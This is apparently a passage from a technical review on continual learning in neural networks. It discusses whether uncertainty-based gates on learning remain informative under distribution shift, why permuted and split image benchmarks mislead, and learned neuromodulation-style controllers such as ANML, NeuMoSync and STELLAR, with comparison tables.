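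Farquhar and Gal's experiments also show why stored examples need a separate control. Variational continual learning (VCL) is a Bayesian method that carries a probability distribution over the network's weights from one task to the next, and its developers often add a small set of stored examples. Without these examples, VCL remembered only the latest pair of digits. Farquhar and Gal conclude that the stored examples, 40 per task, explained all of VCL's apparent success. Brna and colleagues trained no other method on the image sequence in their drone study, so a similar question remains open about what produced their results.

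### Whether uncertainty stays informative when the data shift

A gate has to work when the data change, which is when uncertainty estimates are least reliable. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that image classifiers often become overconfident on shifted data. It attributes this to their reliance on fine visual detail, which such shifts tend to alter. An overconfident network has low entropy, so a gate that opens as entropy rises would stay nearly shut.

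Confidence can stay calibrated when the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the exact condition for this, which is weaker than requiring the old and new inputs to have the same distribution. In continual learning, however, the right answers may change as well.

Training can also help. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method with lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of image corruption tested. *CALIBER* (2026) reports improved calibration of language models on two sets of questions unlike their training data, but describes such shifts as still challenging.

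Those results concern a model that has finished training, whereas a gate has to measure a model that is still changing. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a language model's confidence rose until about step 100 of training on competition mathematics. A fixed threshold would therefore let through a different share of examples early and late in training. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) used a training method designed for continual learning to teach models to use software tools. After this training, the models' stated confidence on chemistry questions was no longer related to their accuracy. The paper also describes "calibration forgetting", a related problem that occurs when training continues on a second subject.

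*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compared saved versions of three language models from different stages of training to test whether confidence followed each model's knowledge as it changed. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. One model's confidence in its most probable answer scored 0.886 on quiz questions, but 0.760 on questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. On a given question of this second kind, the version that answered correctly was the more confident one only about two-thirds of the time.

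A control in the same paper makes the overall scores much less impressive. It applied confidence values from an early version of the model to later versions, ignoring everything the model had learned since. On a similar set of questions, these old values still scored about 0.83, because easy questions mostly stay easy. On the questions where knowledge had changed, they scored exactly 0.5. A gate could therefore use a confidence measure that scores well overall but carries almost no information about what the network has just learned or lost. The decline to 0.760 was less severe, so confidence did carry some information about the changes. Training one confidence estimator on several versions of a model improved the score.

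Forgetting can also make the uncertainty signal less reliable. Farquhar and Gal tested whether disagreement among a Bayesian network's predictions could separate tasks it had seen from tasks it hadn't. When generated replay was already protecting the network from forgetting, the separation was perfect (AUC 1), and uncertainty rose sharply at the start of each new task. With variational continual learning, the AUC was 0.76, because the network also became uncertain about tasks it had learned some time ago. After four tasks, it was nearly as uncertain about the second as about the fifth, which it had never seen.

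### What permuted and split images leave out

Many of the gates in earlier sections have their best results on permuted or split image sets. Farquhar and Gal argue that a realistic test needs five things: later tasks that resemble earlier ones, outputs shared across tasks, no task labels during testing, no unrestricted access to old data, and more than two tasks. Permuted MNIST fails the first requirement because its shuffled pixels look like nothing the network has seen, whereas a robot's camera images still look familiar when it drives onto new ground.

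Farquhar and Gal trained networks on one task and measured predictive entropy early in the next. It averaged 0.453 when the second task permuted the pixels, but only 0.003 when it introduced five new digits, because the network confidently classified them as old ones. With these values, a decay of 0.9 and an entropy scale of 0.1, NGM-SGD's formula would make the learning step 2.1 times its normal size on permuted digits and leave it almost unchanged on new ones. A weight like EAFT's, scaled to ten classes, would be about 0.20 for permuted digits and 0.001 for new ones, so the network would barely learn the new digits. An entropy gate that works well on permuted images may therefore miss the arrival of new classes, which is a more ordinary kind of change.

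Permuted images also favour methods that protect important weights, because they produce fewer confident mistakes. Confident mistakes produce large gradients, which overwhelm the penalty for moving old weights. Farquhar and Gal tried strengthening VCL's penalty by factors of up to 1,000 on split digits, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. They infer that the penalty also pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

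Split benchmarks are more realistic, but they also hide forgetting if the network is given the identity of the current task. When Farquhar and Gal supplied it, even VCL without stored examples did well. Switching to pictures of clothing made the tests harder, but exposed VCL's forgetting only when they withheld the task identity. Using a harder dataset therefore can't make up for supplying the task identity.

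A recent comparison suggests that results still don't transfer well. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on permuted digits and Split CIFAR-100. The table shows four of them. "Old" is the final accuracy on earlier tasks, and "new" is the average accuracy on the last quarter of tasks as the network learned them. HAT learns a mask for each task and must be told which task it faces.

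| Method | Permuted MNIST, old | Permuted MNIST, new | Split CIFAR-100, old | Split CIFAR-100, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 46.2% | 62.1% | 4.6% | 90.0% |
| HAT | 22.2% | 25.8% | 25.0% | 49.5% |
| Replay | 63.0% | 68.1% | 7.4% | 37.9% |
| NeuMoSync with replay | 64.0% | 75.6% | 18.9% | 95.7% |

Of the seven methods, HAT had the lowest accuracy on old permuted-digit tasks and the highest on old Split CIFAR-100 tasks. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.18, so success on one benchmark did not usefully predict success on the other. HAT's low score on permuted digits probably reflects poor learning more than forgetting, since it reached only 25.8% on the late tasks. EWC had the opposite problem on Split CIFAR-100, where it learned the new tasks well but forgot nearly all of the old ones.

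### Gates that a network learns for itself

Designers can let training find a gate instead of calculating one from uncertainty. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Continually Learn* with a method called ANML. One network classifies images. A second network receives the same image and multiplies some of the first network's internal signals by numbers between 0 and 1. When the multiplier is near 0, the signal hardly affects the answer, and the connections that depend on it hardly change. The paper argues that gating only learning isn't enough, because old and new skills can also interfere when the network produces an answer.

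To train the gate, ANML first takes 20 learning steps on one handwritten character. It then measures the errors on that character and on 64 random images of others, and works back through the 20 steps to work out how to change the gate and the starting weights. This trains the gate for learning and retention together. After 20,000 such rounds on 963 characters, the network could learn 600 new characters in sequence. However, the method needs a large supply of similar tasks in advance, and it revisits old characters throughout that preparation.

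NeuMoSync avoids the separate preparation. A small controller reads the current image and a summary of each neuron's recent activity, and sends each neuron four numbers. Two of them set its incoming weights:

effective weight = a × current weight + b × slow copy

The slow copy is a running average of past weights. The other two numbers change how the neuron responds to negative input and add a constant to its output. Ordinary gradient descent trains the controller along with the network, without marked task boundaries or any explicit measure of uncertainty.

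On one benchmark, the size of *a* fell sharply whenever the task changed and the loss jumped. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues designed their gain to increase when uncertainty rises. The two systems differ in too many respects to show which response is better, but the learned controller evidently didn't learn the noradrenaline-inspired rule.

NeuMoSync's main purpose is to preserve plasticity, and its largest gains came on a test where the network had to memorize random labels for CIFAR-10 images, with new labels in every task. It averaged 64.7%, compared with 38.2% for the next best method in the main comparison of learning speed. ANML, trained in advance on such tasks, reached 14.3%, though it slightly outperformed NeuMoSync on two split benchmarks. Razavi Rohani and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their system on the random-label test, where guessing scores 10%:

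| Version | All tasks | Last tenth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Controller reset after each task, with four times the training | 59.4% | 57.9% |
| Controller that doesn't apply the same rule to every neuron | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Response to negative input only | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Multiplier on current weights only | 22.5% | 11.5% |
| Multiplier on slow copy only | 11.9% | 11.4% |

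The reset version shows that the controller carries something useful from task to task. In another test, all neurons shared the same two weight multipliers, much as a neuromodulator reaches many cells at once. Accuracy fell but didn't collapse. When the image was removed from the controller's input, accuracy declined gradually over many tasks.

These ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) are thorough, but none of them gives the controller a measure of uncertainty or shuffles its signals, so they can't show whether uncertainty would have been a better guide or needed less computation. NeuMoSync also takes about twice as long as the basic network to process and learn from each batch, so another method given the same computing time could train longer or replay more.

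Razavi Rohani and colleagues don't present NeuMoSync as a remedy for forgetting by itself. For the tests of retention, they gave it and ordinary replay the same memory of 4,000 examples. Their measure, "Average Forgetting", is actually the final accuracy on old tasks, so higher is better, and it doesn't subtract how well the network had learned those tasks. Subtracting it from the average accuracy during learning gives a rough estimate of the loss:

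| Benchmark | Replay: during learning | Replay: old tasks at the end | Loss | NeuMoSync with replay: during learning | NeuMoSync with replay: old tasks at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 71.4% | 63.0% | 8 | 75.6% | 64.0% | 12 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 61.6% | 31 | 93.2% | 66.5% | 27 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 7.4% | 68 | 94.4% | 18.9% | 75 |
| Split Tiny ImageNet | 90.2% | 32.2% | 58 | 91.3% | 41.0% | 50 |

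NeuMoSync finished with higher accuracy on old tasks in all four benchmarks, but it lost fewer points in only two of them. In the other two, it finished ahead because it had learned more. On Split CIFAR-100, it lost more points but kept a larger share of what it had learned, about 20% compared with 10%. Like learner Y, it is the better learner in these tests, but only part of its advantage comes from forgetting less.

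### Systems with many brain-inspired parts

Causes are much harder to separate when a system combines several mechanisms. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) is the final report of a four-year project run by HRL Laboratories, an American research company. The project developed nine components, including neuromodulation, memory consolidation during sleep, the growth of new neurons, and reflexes. It then built a complete system and tested it in a driving simulator with changing weather, vehicles and traffic rules.

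The complete system performed about 25% better than conventional networks that each learned one task, and it learned about 7.5 times as efficiently. But the two differed in several ways at once, so the gains could come from sleep-like consolidation, the reflexes or practice on related tasks. They are not specific evidence that an uncertainty signal helps.

The project did test some components separately. It tested its attention component on pairs of noisy digits, like those Zou and colleagues used, with the noradrenaline signal, the acetylcholine signal or both removed. Zou and colleagues kept the weights fixed, so this kind of test can show whether the signals help the network switch goals, but not whether they reduce forgetting in a system that keeps learning to drive.

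Nine components can be switched on and off in 512 combinations, too many for most projects to test thoroughly. Removing one component at a time takes only nine further experiments, but it can miss a useful component if another does the same job. Testing each component alone can miss one that helps only in combination with others. In NeuMoSync, the multiplier on the slow copy achieved almost nothing alone, yet removing it from the full system clearly reduced performance. Testing a system with separate acetylcholine and noradrenaline signals takes at least four versions: both signals, each one alone, and neither. Experiments on a single signal would miss any interaction between the two, such as the one in Yu and Dayan's model.
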